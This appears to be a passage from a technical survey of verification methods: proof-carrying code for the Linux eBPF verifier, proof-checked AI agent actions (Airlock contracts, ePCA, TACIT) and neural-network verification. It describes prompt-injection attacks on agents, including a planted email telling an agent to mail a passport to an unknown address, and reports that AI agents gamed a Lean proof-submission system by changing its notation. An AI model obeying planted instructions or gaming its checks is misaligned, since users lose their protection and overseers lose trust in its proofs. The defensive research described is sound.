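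The verifier also rejects many safe programs, because it tracks a separate range for each value and so loses the connection between two values. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example with an 800-byte buffer. The program first records a user program's chain of active function calls, which takes up *u* bytes, at most 800. It then records the kernel's own chain of calls, starting at byte *u* and using at most the remaining 800 − *u* bytes.

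If the first record takes up 300 bytes, the second can have 500, and the two together never go past byte 800. But the verifier tracks only that the second record's starting position and length each lie between 0 and 800. It adds the two upper limits and calculates that the program could write up to byte 1,600, far beyond the buffer, even though that would require *u* to be 800 and 0 at the same time.

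### Proofs for the cases the verifier can't decide

Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, proposed to add proofs to Linux for such cases only. In his eBPF Certificate Framework, BCF, the existing verifier analyses the program as before. When it is about to reject an access, it goes back over the instructions that led there and writes down exactly how they calculated the relevant values. It combines this with the claim that the access goes wrong. For the buffer, the resulting formula is, in essence:

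0 ≤ *u* ≤ 800 and *u* + (800 − *u*) > 800

If no value of *u* satisfies the formula, the access is safe. The kernel pauses its analysis and passes the formula to a program outside the kernel, which runs the SMT solver cvc5. The solver returns a proof that no such value exists. The kernel checks this proof and resumes the analysis.

The proof for the buffer has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. Twenty of the steps establish that the second record starts at byte *u*. They are needed because the program widens *u* from 32 to 64 bits to calculate an address, and the verifier cuts the result back to 32 bits. The proof then cancels *u* against −*u*, which leaves 800 as the position where the record ends. This reduces the formula to the claim that 800 is greater than 800, which is false, so the proof is complete.

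The solver has more than 500,000 lines of code, but only the checker in the kernel, which has about 5,000, has to be correct. With BCF, the kernel accepted 403 of 512 programs that the verifier had rejected. The largest proof in the tests was 8.4 megabytes and took about three seconds to check.

Cai and Nagarakatte have also built a variant called Proof-Carrying BPF, in which the compiler runs a copy of the verifier in advance and stores the necessary proofs in the program file. The kernel then doesn't have to pause, which brings the system closer to the original 1996 design for proof-carrying code.

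The kernel's maintainers may still prefer to improve the verifier. *Re*, the maintainer Starovoitov's (2025) first response to BCF, was by his account not yet a review, but it observed that many of the rejected programs failed for similar reasons. He asked what gaps the verifier had beyond the three examples in Sun's research paper. If a few patterns cause most of the rejections, a few targeted changes to the verifier might achieve much of what the proofs do. But each change also makes the verifier more complicated, and that complexity leads to errors like the one from 2018.

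### Thirteen faults in a proof checker

A small checker can still be wrong. When Cai and colleagues began to describe BCF's checker in Lean, they found 13 faults in it. The worst was that, in certain steps, the checker accepted any equation the proof's author wrote. These steps were common in honest proofs. They made up 7.2% of all steps in one set of tests, and the proof for the 800-byte buffer contains at least one.

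Six faults were in the logical rules. One rule simplified comparisons such as *y*·*a* < *x*·*a* to *y* < *x* when *a* is positive. This is correct for ordinary whole numbers but not for machine numbers that wrap around. Signed 8-bit numbers run from −128 to 127, so 64 · 2 wraps around to −128. For *y* = 64, *x* = 0 and *a* = 2, the original comparison is −128 < 0, which is true, but the simplified one is 64 < 0, which is false. Foundational proof-carrying code was meant to exclude this kind of error, and the researchers discovered it when they tried to prove the rule and failed.

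Four more faults were missing checks on the inputs to a rule. The last two were memory errors, one of which let the checker write past the end of an array.

The researchers used the multiplication fault to build a 13-step proof that refutes any formula. A Linux kernel with BCF's checker accepted their forged proofs. An attacker could therefore have used BCF to get an unsafe program past a safety check that would have stopped it without BCF.

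Sun had tested the checker on a large collection of proofs, and tools that look for memory errors had reported none. But those proofs came from cvc5, which is designed to produce valid ones. An attacker can submit any sequence of bytes as a proof.

### Keel, a checker with its own proof

Keel is a replacement for BCF's checker that accepts the same proof files. Cai and colleagues first wrote a simple version in Lean and proved that if it accepts a proof, nothing can satisfy the formula from the verifier. They used the invariant that every conclusion reached so far follows from the formula. Each of the 50 kinds of proof step preserves it. An accepted proof ends with the conclusion "false", and a formula that implies "false" cannot be satisfied.

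The kernel can't run Lean programs, so the researchers wrote a second version in a small subset of C defined inside Lean. They proved that this version accepts a proof only if the simple version does, that it never accesses memory wrongly, and that it frees all the memory it allocates. They also proved that its running time and memory use grow at most in proportion to the size of the input. Without such a limit, an attacker could stall the kernel with a small file that takes hours to check. Keel enforces the limit with a time budget and a memory budget, and rejects the proof if either runs out. The budgets could in principle make Keel reject a valid proof, but this never happened in the tests.

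The researchers ran Keel and BCF's checker on 1,588 program files, mostly from widely used projects, and both kernels loaded the same 1,226. On 1,891 separate proof files, Keel accepted all 1,522 that BCF's checker accepted, plus 16 more valid ones. Keel didn't crash, hang or leak memory when given 64 million randomly altered proofs. It also rejected the forged proofs.

Keel was also 1.3 times faster overall inside the kernel. Most proofs took 12 to 13 microseconds with either checker, but on the slowest 1.4% Keel was twice as fast. It stores each expression only once, so it can compare two expressions by comparing their positions in memory. However, it uses slightly more memory, typically peaking at 13 kilobytes compared with 10.

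Keel shows a way around ExoBPF's size problem. The proofs about Keel's checker are long, and those for the C version's correctness and resource limits alone take about 65,000 lines of Lean, or ten for every line of C. But these proofs stay on the developers' machines. The kernel checks only the proofs about individual programs, and most of those proofs are small. The long proofs have also become easier to produce, since Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon helped write both the checker and its proofs. Adding a simplification rule takes a median of 35 lines of Lean and no change to the checker's functions.

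The trusted computing base still includes Lean's kernel, the definitions of machine arithmetic and of the C subset, the assumptions about the Linux functions that Keel calls, a 268-line program that prints the C code, and the C compiler. It also includes the whole eBPF verifier, which matters more than the rest because it decides when to request a proof and which formula the proof must refute. If the verifier wrongly classifies an access as safe, as it did in 2018, it doesn't request a proof for Keel to check.

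Fink proposes closing this gap by requiring a certificate for the whole program. The supplier would provide the loop invariants and the ranges of all pointers, and a checker in the kernel would confirm them without doing any search itself. A first prototype handles a limited range of programs, including some with loops. The checker would need a complete written policy for eBPF, covering the rules now set in the verifier's code, and Fink asks the Linux developers whether anyone could maintain such a policy.

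## Requiring an AI agent to prove each action safe

Proof-carrying code assumes that the whole program exists before anyone runs it. An AI agent, a language model that acts through tools such as email or a payment service, has no such program. It might book a hotel, read the reply and then decide what to do next, and the reply may contain text that someone planted to mislead it. Nobody can write a useful proof in advance about everything the agent will do. But each action is fully specified by the time the agent requests it, so the agent can supply a proof about that action alone.

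*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) develops this idea for people who rely on agents they can't inspect. In its main example, a travel agency's agent arranges a three-night trip and a visa for a family. One hotel pays the agency a commission, so the family has reason to distrust the agent even when it works as its makers intended.

### The travel contract

Here a contract is an agreement between two parties, not a pair of an assumption and a guarantee about an engineered component. It contains clauses, which must hold at every moment:

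- The agent commits at most 2,000 EUR, including fees.
- The passport goes only to the designated consulate.
- Every hotel the agent books has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The contract also sets a goal of confirmed bookings for all three nights and a granted visa. The family deposits 300 EUR at the start, which doesn't count towards the budget. The agency receives the deposit if the agent reaches the goal, and the family gets it back if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass.

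The agent runs inside the Airlock, an isolated environment that holds the passport and the deposit. The agent can act on the outside world only through five tools, which rate a hotel, book a room, download mail, send the passport and claim payment. Each call must include a proof in Lean. The Airlock checks the proof and makes the call only if it is valid. Otherwise the Airlock returns an error message, and the agent can correct the proof or try something else.

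Each tool has a model that describes every state the system may pass through during a call. A hotel may accept a booking, refuse it or never reply, and the model must allow for each outcome. It must also cover the time before a reply arrives, because a payment service may charge the account before it sends a confirmation. In the payment design that Ciliberto and colleagues describe, the Airlock records each instruction before sending it and keeps the record even if the request times out. A 900 EUR payment that received no reply therefore still counts as 900 EUR.

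### What the agent has to prove

The Airlock combines the clauses, the tool's model and the information visible to the agent into a statement that the agent must prove, which Ciliberto and colleagues call the obligation. It covers every state that satisfies the clauses and matches that information. The agent must prove that, starting from each of these states, the model allows at least one outcome and every state the call may pass through satisfies the clauses.

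Requiring at least one outcome closes a loophole. The model for claiming payment covers only states in which the goal holds, so if the agent claimed payment before the visa arrived, the model would allow no outcomes. "Every outcome satisfies the clauses" would then be true because there would be no outcome to violate them.

Suppose the agent has booked the first night for 900 EUR. A further booking that costs at most *m* has a proof if 900 + *m* ≤ 2,000 and the hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7.

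| Next booking | Total committed | Does a proof exist? |
|---|---|---|
| 500 EUR, hotel rated 8 | 1,400 EUR | Yes |
| 1,100 EUR, hotel rated 8 | 2,000 EUR | Yes |
| 1,101 EUR, hotel rated 8 | 2,001 EUR | No, over budget |
| 260 EUR, hotel rated 5 | 1,160 EUR | No, rating too low |
| 500 EUR, hotel not yet rated | 1,400 EUR | No, no recorded rating |

The booking for 1,100 EUR has a proof even though it leaves no money for the third night. The clauses protect the family's budget, but they don't make the agent plan well.

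In the session that Ciliberto and colleagues describe, the agent tries to book the hotel that pays commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so the Airlock blocks the booking. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5. When it asks again, it gets the same rating, because the contract keeps the first one. Later, the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to an unknown address. The agent tries to send it, but the obligation for that action is false, so no valid proof exists, and the Airlock can block the action without recognising the email as an attack.

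As in proof-carrying code, the recipient's side writes the statement to be proved, so the agent can't substitute an easier one. Ciliberto and colleagues report that AI agents have already exploited a system for submitting Lean proofs by changing its notation. The Airlock can avoid this problem by building the statement directly in the language of Lean's kernel, where the agent's notation has no effect.

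### Changes while the agent is thinking

Finding and checking a proof takes time, and the world may change in the meantime. Ciliberto and colleagues describe an agent that runs computing jobs in the cloud on a budget. Suppose the budget is 100 EUR, the bill has reached 90 EUR, and the current jobs cost 12 EUR an hour. Stopping all jobs can take ten minutes, so the clauses require the budget to cover the bill plus ten more minutes of computing, a total of 92 EUR at the current rate.

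While the agent thinks, the Airlock repeats a control step, say every five minutes. This step waits if waiting is safe and otherwise stops the jobs. Each five-minute wait adds 1 EUR to the bill.

The agent now asks to launch more jobs, which would raise the cost to 24 EUR an hour and the reserve to 4 EUR. Its request must state how many control steps may pass before the launch. If it allows six, the bill may reach 96 EUR by then, and 96 + 4 = 100, so a proof exists. If it allows seven, the bill may reach 97 EUR and no proof exists. The request expires if the Airlock hasn't accepted the proof within the stated number of steps.

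### Why the clauses hold for every agent

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever the agent intends and whatever requests and proofs it sends. The argument resembles the one for the braking car. The Airlock starts the contract only in a state that satisfies the clauses. The agent has proved that each accepted call preserves them, and somebody proved before the contract began that every control step does too.

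The theorem assumes that the proof checker is sound, that the models include everything the tools can do, that the proof about the control step is correct, and that the Airlock runs as designed. Ciliberto and colleagues wrote the definitions and proofs in Lean.

So far this is a theorem about the Airlock's records. It implies that the family's money is safe only if the records match the world, the clauses imply the protection the family wants, and the agent can act only through the Airlock. An agent with its own copy of the family's card details could bypass the Airlock, and its proofs would not protect the money.

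The agency gets some protection too, because the family can't refuse to pay once the agent has proved that it reached the goal. Until then, the Airlock doesn't release the deposit.

### When a permission rule is enough

Most existing defences use permission rules, which allow or refuse a request according to its content and sometimes its history. Ciliberto and colleagues consider a rule that caps each night at 600 EUR. Three nights then cost at most 1,800 EUR, so the rule is safe. But it refuses a first night at 900 EUR even if the next two cost 500 EUR each, when the total of 1,900 EUR would also be safe.

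A better rule would accept that trip by keeping a running total and allowing a booking whenever the new total is at most 2,000 EUR and the hotel's rating is at least 7. This rule accepts exactly the bookings that have a proof, so in this case proofs give the agent no extra freedom. But if the agent supplies proofs, the contract's author doesn't have to work out the rule and show that it is safe. Both tasks are easy for a budget but can be hard for other clauses.

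The braking condition for the example car is also a permission rule, and a crude version of it blocks safe actions too. If it always requires enough room for full acceleration, the car may have to brake when it could safely hold its speed. The version that uses the proposed acceleration avoids this.

Proofs have an advantage where no algorithm can decide every case. Suppose an agent wants to install a program it has written, and a clause says that installed programs must never delete the backups. No algorithm can correctly decide whether every program obeys this clause, so any rule that keeps out all dangerous programs must also refuse some harmless ones. The agent might still prove that its own program is harmless. Ciliberto and colleagues prove a general version of this result, but their result doesn't guarantee that the agent will find a proof in time, or at all.

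### Consistent with the rules, or safe in every case?

In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose ePCA, a system that uses a solver to decide each request instead of requiring a written proof. The agent submits its action in a fixed format, and a simple translator turns it into a formula. The SMT solver Z3 then looks for values that satisfy this formula, the description of the current state and the safety rules together. If such values exist, the action runs.

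This test shows only that the action could turn out safely. Suppose the travel agent has committed 900 EUR and wants a room for 1,000 EUR, to which the hotel may add a fee *f* of up to 150 EUR. The solver receives these conditions:

total = 900 + 1,000 + *f*, 0 ≤ *f* ≤ 150, total ≤ 2,000

A fee of 50 EUR satisfies them, so the booking would go ahead. If the hotel then charged 150 EUR, the total would be 2,050 EUR. To show that the booking is safe in every case, the system should have the solver look for a violation instead. The last condition becomes total > 2,000, and the booking runs only if no solution exists. Here *f* = 150 is a solution, so the system would refuse the booking. The proposed extension to the Linux verifier also has the solver look for a violation.

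The two tests agree when an action has only one possible outcome. Wu and colleagues assume this by modelling the next state as determined by the current state and the action. They also assume that the formula includes all of the action's effects. Their safety theorem depends on both assumptions, and the first is false for hotels, payment services and most other outside tools. Reversing the question would be a small change that fixes the problem, provided that the formula describes all the possible outcomes.

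Wu and colleagues tested ePCA on bank transfers with a daily limit of 500. The attacks split a large transfer into small ones or tried to change the limit. ePCA made no mistakes with any of the five models that produced valid runs. A language model acting as judge was right between 43% and 100% of the time, depending on which model it was judging. Permission rules were right only 50% of the time for four of the models, but these rules examined each transfer separately, so the result mainly shows the value of keeping a running total, which a rule can do without a solver.

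The solver took 0.44 milliseconds per decision, compared with about 15 seconds for the judge. In a second test, a model tried for 12 rounds to send confidential data to the internet. ePCA let the model read the data but blocked the data from leaving the internal network. Wu and colleagues present both tests as illustrations rather than representative benchmarks.

### Code that cannot leak what it reads

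Permission rules are especially poor at preventing leaks. An agent may be allowed to read a private file and to contact a company's AI model over the internet. Each action is acceptable on its own, but together they can reveal the file. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called TACIT that addresses this problem. The agent writes short programs in the language Scala, and the compiler rejects unsafe ones before they run.

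A capability is a value that gives a program access to something, such as a file or the network. In TACIT, the type of a function records which capabilities the function can use. Secret data arrives in a wrapper, and the agent can process it only with functions that use no capabilities:

```
secret.map(text => text.toUpperCase)
secret.map(text => { f.write(text); text })
```

The compiler accepts the first line but rejects the second because the function uses the file `f`. The result of the first line stays in the wrapper. If the agent prints it, the user sees the text but the agent sees only asterisks. A trusted model on the user's computer can summarise wrapped documents, and the summaries stay wrapped.

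Odersky and colleagues ran 131 trials with each of two models. In 120 trials, an ordinary task was combined with planted instructions, and in the other 11 the user asked for secrets directly or under a pretext. With the wrapper, neither model leaked anything. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. The wrapper did not make the agents less useful. Sonnet completed 99% of the ordinary tasks with it and 83% without it, although the researchers suspect that the gap partly reflects limits on time and turns.

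Agents also performed about as well writing Scala as they did calling tools directly. On simulated customer service, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT. On real software bugs, the one model tested solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it.

The comparison with CaMeL, an earlier system that applies rules to data according to where it came from, is less one-sided. On AgentDojo, a standard collection of attacks on agents, each system let 1 of 1,926 attacks succeed. In TACIT's case, the agent quoted a public hotel review that recommended another hotel, which the policy allowed. The two systems' usefulness differed widely in some cases, though Odersky and colleagues call it comparable. With one model, TACIT completed 53% of office tasks and CaMeL 81%. With another, TACIT completed 64% of travel tasks and CaMeL 1%.

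TACIT's users have to trust the Scala compiler, the library that provides the capabilities, the software that runs the programs, and the local model. This is far more code than a proof assistant's kernel. Researchers have written machine-checked proofs for the underlying type system, but not yet for the restricted version of Scala that TACIT uses. The types also don't prevent a program from revealing a secret through how long it runs. They track what a program can access rather than how much it spends, so the library would need an ordinary check to enforce the travel budget.

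### Certificates that keep the evidence private

A travel agency might want to prove that a trip is within budget without revealing what it pays each hotel. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes a method in which a compiler translates the policy into arithmetic, where 0 means true and any positive number means false. "The total is 900 + 500" becomes (total − 1,400)², which is 0 for a total of 1,400 and 10,000 for a false total of 1,300. The budget condition becomes 0 if the total is within budget and 1 if not. "And" becomes addition, so the sum is 0 only if both conditions hold, and "or" becomes multiplication.

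The agent then attaches a short cryptographic proof that it has data for which the whole expression equals 0. The recipient can check the proof without seeing the data or repeating the calculation. Because any data that makes the expression equal 0 will do, an agent could satisfy the rating clause with an invented rating unless the policy also required, for example, the rater's digital signature.

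Gabbay proves that the arithmetic matches the logic. People still have to trust the policy, the compiler and the settings of the cryptographic system, and the guarantee allows for a small probability of error.

| Design | What the system checks | What people have to trust | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission rules | The request meets a fixed rule | The rule and its enforcement | Benchmarks for some systems, such as CaMeL |
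| Proof-Carrying Contracts | Every outcome in the model satisfies the clauses | Clauses, tool models, Airlock, proof checker | Theorems in Lean, no measurements |
| ePCA | The action is consistent with the safety rules | Rules, translator, solver, one outcome per action | Written proof, two small tests |
| TACIT | The code uses only the capabilities its types allow | Compiler, library, runtime software, local model | Several benchmarks, partial proofs |
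| Cryptographic certificates | Some data satisfy the policy | Policy, compiler, cryptography | Theorem about the translation, no measurements |

Of the four newer designs, TACIT has the best practical evidence and Proof-Carrying Contracts has the most general theorem. Nobody has yet measured how often an agent can find the proofs that the Airlock requires, or what resources this takes. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend that such a study also count rejected calls and completed tasks, because an Airlock could avoid every contract violation by rejecting every call.

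### What the clauses miss

A tool model can be wrong. If the booking model omits a local tax that hotels charge on arrival, the Airlock's records may show 2,000 EUR while the family pays 2,060 EUR, and every proof will still be valid. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the parties list such assumptions before signing and agree who is responsible for each. That agreement may get the family its money back, but it doesn't prevent the overcharge.

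Some clauses depend on judgements that no formula can express, such as whether a hotel is good. The parties therefore choose a rater in advance, for example a particular language model with a fixed prompt, and treat its verdict as the truth. They need to keep the first verdict, because otherwise an agent could ask repeatedly until a poor hotel passed. If the hotel had a 10% chance of scoring at least 7 each time, an agent that could ask 20 times would have an 88% chance of success. Even with this rule, a hotel can write its description to please the rater, and then the proof rests on a misleading score.

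The clauses may also omit something that everyone took for granted. The travel contract doesn't require the three hotels to be in the same city, and it lets the agent book two hotels for the same night. Ciliberto and colleagues propose that AI systems search for trips that are permitted but useless and show them to the parties before they sign, but they have not tested how well this works.

Even a contract that accurately records what both parties want can harm other people. Two companies could use an Airlock to enforce an agreement to keep prices high, and every action under it would come with a valid proof. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest requiring additional approval or disclosure for some contracts, but someone outside the contract would have to decide which ones.

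## Proving what a neural network does on a set of inputs

The checks described so far examine what an AI system proposes. Engineers can also prove properties of the trained network itself, usually that every input in a given region produces an output in an allowed set.

Suppose the example car has a small network that proposes an acceleration from only the gap and the speed. Engineers might try to prove that, for every speed from 9 to 10 m/s and every gap from 13 to 14 metres, the network proposes braking at 2 m/s² or harder. The worst case is 10 m/s with 13 metres left. By the earlier formula for a proposed acceleration, a car that brakes at 2 m/s² for one cycle needs 12.995 metres in total to stop, so it can stop in time.

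*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that verification tools look for a counterexample, an input in the region that produces a disallowed output, much as an SMT solver does for a program. If there is no counterexample, the property is true.

### A network with two neurons

Most of the networks that these tools handle consist of ReLU neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. The following network has two of them, and its inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ each lie between 0 and 1:

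*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂)
*h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)
*y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂

The property to prove is *y* ≥ 0.

Interval bounds, the method that needs the least computation, track only the smallest and largest possible value of each quantity. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ lies between 0 and 2, so *h*₁ does too. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, so *h*₂ lies between 0 and 1. Therefore *y* lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2, so this method can't rule out a negative *y*. In fact, *y* can't be −1, because that would require *h*₁ = 0, which happens only when both inputs are 0, and *h*₂ = 1, which happens only when *x*₁ is 1. The method misses this because it discards the relationship between the two neurons, much as the Linux verifier discarded the relationship between the two records in the 800-byte buffer.

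The error from using intervals grows quickly with network depth. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced tighter bounds with intervals in parts of several networks, the results changed by up to 5.6 in a network with four layers of 256 neurons and by up to 792 in one with six.

Linear relaxation keeps some of the lost connection by enclosing each neuron between straight lines. Write *z* for *x*₁ − *x*₂. The graph of ReLU(*z*) is flat up to 0 and then rises, and between *z* = −1 and *z* = 1 it never goes above the line (*z* + 1)/2. So *h*₂ is at most (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2. The other neuron needs no approximation, because *x*₁ + *x*₂ is never negative and *h*₁ simply equals it. This gives

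*y* ≥ *x*₁ + *x*₂ − (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 = (*x*₁ + 3*x*₂ − 1)/2

The right-hand side has a minimum of −1/2, when both inputs are 0. That is better than −1 but still doesn't prove the property. CROWN, a widely used method of this kind, carries such lines through every layer back to the inputs. A refinement, α-CROWN, also adjusts the slopes of the lower lines to tighten the bound. It wouldn't help here, because the bound on *y* uses only the upper line.

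Branch and bound treats the two sides of the bend in the graph separately. If *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂, then *h*₂ = *x*₁ − *x*₂, and *y* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 2*x*₂. If *x*₁ < *x*₂, then *h*₂ = 0 and *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂. Neither expression can be negative, so the property is true for every input.

Some tools instead cut the input region into smaller boxes. This works well for networks with few inputs, but it would never finish this proof, because the box in the corner at *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 0 always contains points on both sides of the bend. If that box is a square with side *s*, linear relaxation gives a lower bound of −*s*/2, which is negative however small the square is.

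Solver-based methods translate the whole network into constraints and leave the search to a general-purpose program. For *h*₂, the translation adds a variable *δ* that must be 0 or 1:

*h*₂ ≥ 0, *h*₂ ≥ *x*₁ − *x*₂, *h*₂ ≤ *δ*, *h*₂ ≤ *x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1 − *δ*

If *δ* = 1, the second and fourth constraints force *h*₂ to equal *x*₁ − *x*₂. If *δ* = 0, the first and third force it to be 0. A solver for such mixed constraints then finds that the smallest possible *y* is 0. SMT solvers can do the same job with "either-or" conditions in place of *δ*. NeuralSAT, a tool that borrows techniques from them, also records combinations of neuron states that turned out to be impossible, so it can skip every later case that contains one.

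### Sound and complete tools

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Interval bounds and linear relaxation are sound but incomplete. On the small network, they would answer "unknown" about a true property. Branch and bound can be both sound and complete, since it keeps splitting until it has an answer.

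Checking every case can take a long time, because each neuron that could be on either side of its bend doubles the number of cases. Twenty such neurons give about a million cases, and 300 give about 10⁹⁰. Good bounds settle most neurons without a split, and current tools process thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor. But the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. In practice every tool has a time limit, and even a complete tool returns "unknown" when it reaches the limit.

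Soundness matters more than completeness in a safety argument, because a false proof could let an unsafe network onto the road, while an "unknown" result takes some of the engineers' time.

### The collision-avoidance networks

The field's standard test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 neural networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons, about 13,000 parameters (the numbers set by training) and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. It scores five possible pieces of advice and outputs the one with the lowest score. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. One requires that the output not be "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

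This is a good subject for proof because the inputs are physical quantities. An engineer can read the property, compare it with how aircraft should behave, and disagree with it.

The first tools took seconds to days per check, and some checks never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, gave each tool 116 seconds per check. Three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. PyRAT, one of the three, needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45.

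### The competition of 2026

VNN-COMP has taken place every year since 2020. Participants propose networks and properties, and the organisers run all the tools on cloud computers of equal cost. In 2026, 13 tools took part, and the main track had 3,373 properties. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the properties (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

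| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per property | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Counterexample found | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
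| Photo classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photo classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The 94% figure is not a success rate for networks in general. Almost a third of the properties concern the tiny sentence classifiers, and excluding those properties lowers the figure to 91%. The people who propose properties also choose how hard they are. Some proposers discard the easy ones, and all of them need a set that fits into a few hours of computing.

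The traffic-sign results are the most discouraging for a carmaker. The properties require a network's answer to stay the same when every pixel changes by between 1 and 15 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. No tool proved any of the 45 properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36. Yet two of the three networks recognise more than 95% of German test signs. High accuracy on ordinary photographs therefore seems to be a poor guide to how a network handles slightly altered ones.

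Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 properties with no recorded errors. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using the Opus 4.8 model. AI now does much of the work of writing these tools, as it does for proof assistants, but a neural-network verifier has no small kernel to catch its mistakes.

### Wrong answers

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong. Agate had 955 such answers, partly because a late bug spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58, and α,β-CROWN one. These totals include missing or invalid counterexamples, so not every wrong answer is a false proof. The scoring discourages guessing by deducting 150 points for a wrong answer and awarding 10 for a right one.

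The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. When two tools disagree, they run the network on the supposed counterexample and check whether the output violates the property. A false proof therefore goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. Some participants build networks with known answers to expose such errors. SoundnessBench, for example, contains counterexamples deliberately placed where the standard search methods tend to miss them. The winner's only recorded error was on this benchmark.

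On the vision transformers, ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported proofs of all 200 properties, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. ACT's result could be an advance, but it proved only 35 properties of the CIFAR-100 photo classifiers to α,β-CROWN's 127, and it gave ten wrong answers on other networks. The proposers of the transformer benchmark had removed nearly all the properties for which they could find counterexamples, and they warn that the set may therefore not reveal unsound tools, so the scores don't show whether ACT's 77 extra proofs are valid.

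A tool could remedy this by outputting a proof that a small, separate program checks, as in proof assistants and proof-carrying code. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal for the competition. Until tools do this, the trusted computing base for such a result includes the whole verifier.

### Real numbers and computer numbers

Most verifiers prove a property of the network as if it computed with exact real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round after every operation. Szász and colleagues point out that in the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0, because the format cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1 and rounds it to 2²⁴.

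The two-neuron network can go wrong in this way. With real numbers, *y* is positive whenever *x*₂ is positive, since both 2*x*₂ and *x*₁ + *x*₂ are. But if *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0.000000001, then *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *x*₁ − *x*₂ both round to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. The program therefore computes *y* as exactly 0, which violates the property even though the proof is correct for real numbers.

Rounding also affected the competition. Its 2026 rules require a counterexample to lie exactly inside the input region but allow its output to miss the required value by up to 0.0001. Such a near miss earns full points and doesn't count against a tool that reported a proof. On a set of 50 adaptive cruise control properties, α,β-CROWN received full credit for 34 proofs, and two other tools each received full credit for 17 counterexamples. Since 34 plus 17 is more than 50, at least one property must have had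 both a proof and an accepted counterexample.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) measured how much the difference between real-number and floating-point arithmetic matters for a kind of check that needs less computation. The check uses a number *L*, which limits how fast the lead of a network's top answer can shrink as the input changes. If the lead is 3, *L* is 8 and the input may change by up to 0.3, the lead shrinks by at most 2.4 and the answer stays the same. Murray took a program for this check that researchers had proved correct for real numbers, and looked for images where it was wrong about the network as executed in floating point.

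For three ordinary image classifiers, such errors existed only for extremely small changes to the input, of about two millionths or less. Murray found none at the usual settings. He then altered the networks by adding a million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling the effect in the next layer. With real numbers this makes almost no difference, but in floating point the huge values swamp the small ones that carry the answer. The altered digit classifier was still right on 98.33% of test images, compared with 98.40% before, and the check still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images. For at least 24 of those, a permitted change produced a different answer. After making the same alteration to a classifier of small colour photos, Murray refuted at least 370 approvals, or 7.9%.

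Szász and colleagues went further and built networks that detect the order or precision of the computer's arithmetic and change their behaviour in response. These networks misled every verifier the researchers tested. Both attacks require control of the weights, so a carmaker that trains its own network is at less risk than one that buys it from an unknown supplier. The carmaker that buys its network also has more need of a proof, because it has less reason to trust whoever trained it.

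To allow for rounding, Murray's own certifier calculates how far it could move the outputs anywhere in the region and requires the lead to exceed that as well. The certifier rejected every approval that his counterexamples had refuted, and it rejected few valid ones except on the colour photos. Machine-checked proofs in Rocq support the theory, but not the Python program that applies it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes writing the network as a C program and verifying that program, rounding included. This fixes the order of operations, but on parallel hardware the order can vary between runs, and Szász and colleagues know of no verifier that is sound in that case.

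### Robust and wrong

Most of the image properties in the competition concern local robustness, which means the network must give the same label to a particular image and to every image within a small distance of it. This is easy to write down because it refers only to the network's answers and to numbers. It doesn't require a formula that defines a pedestrian in pixels, which no one has.

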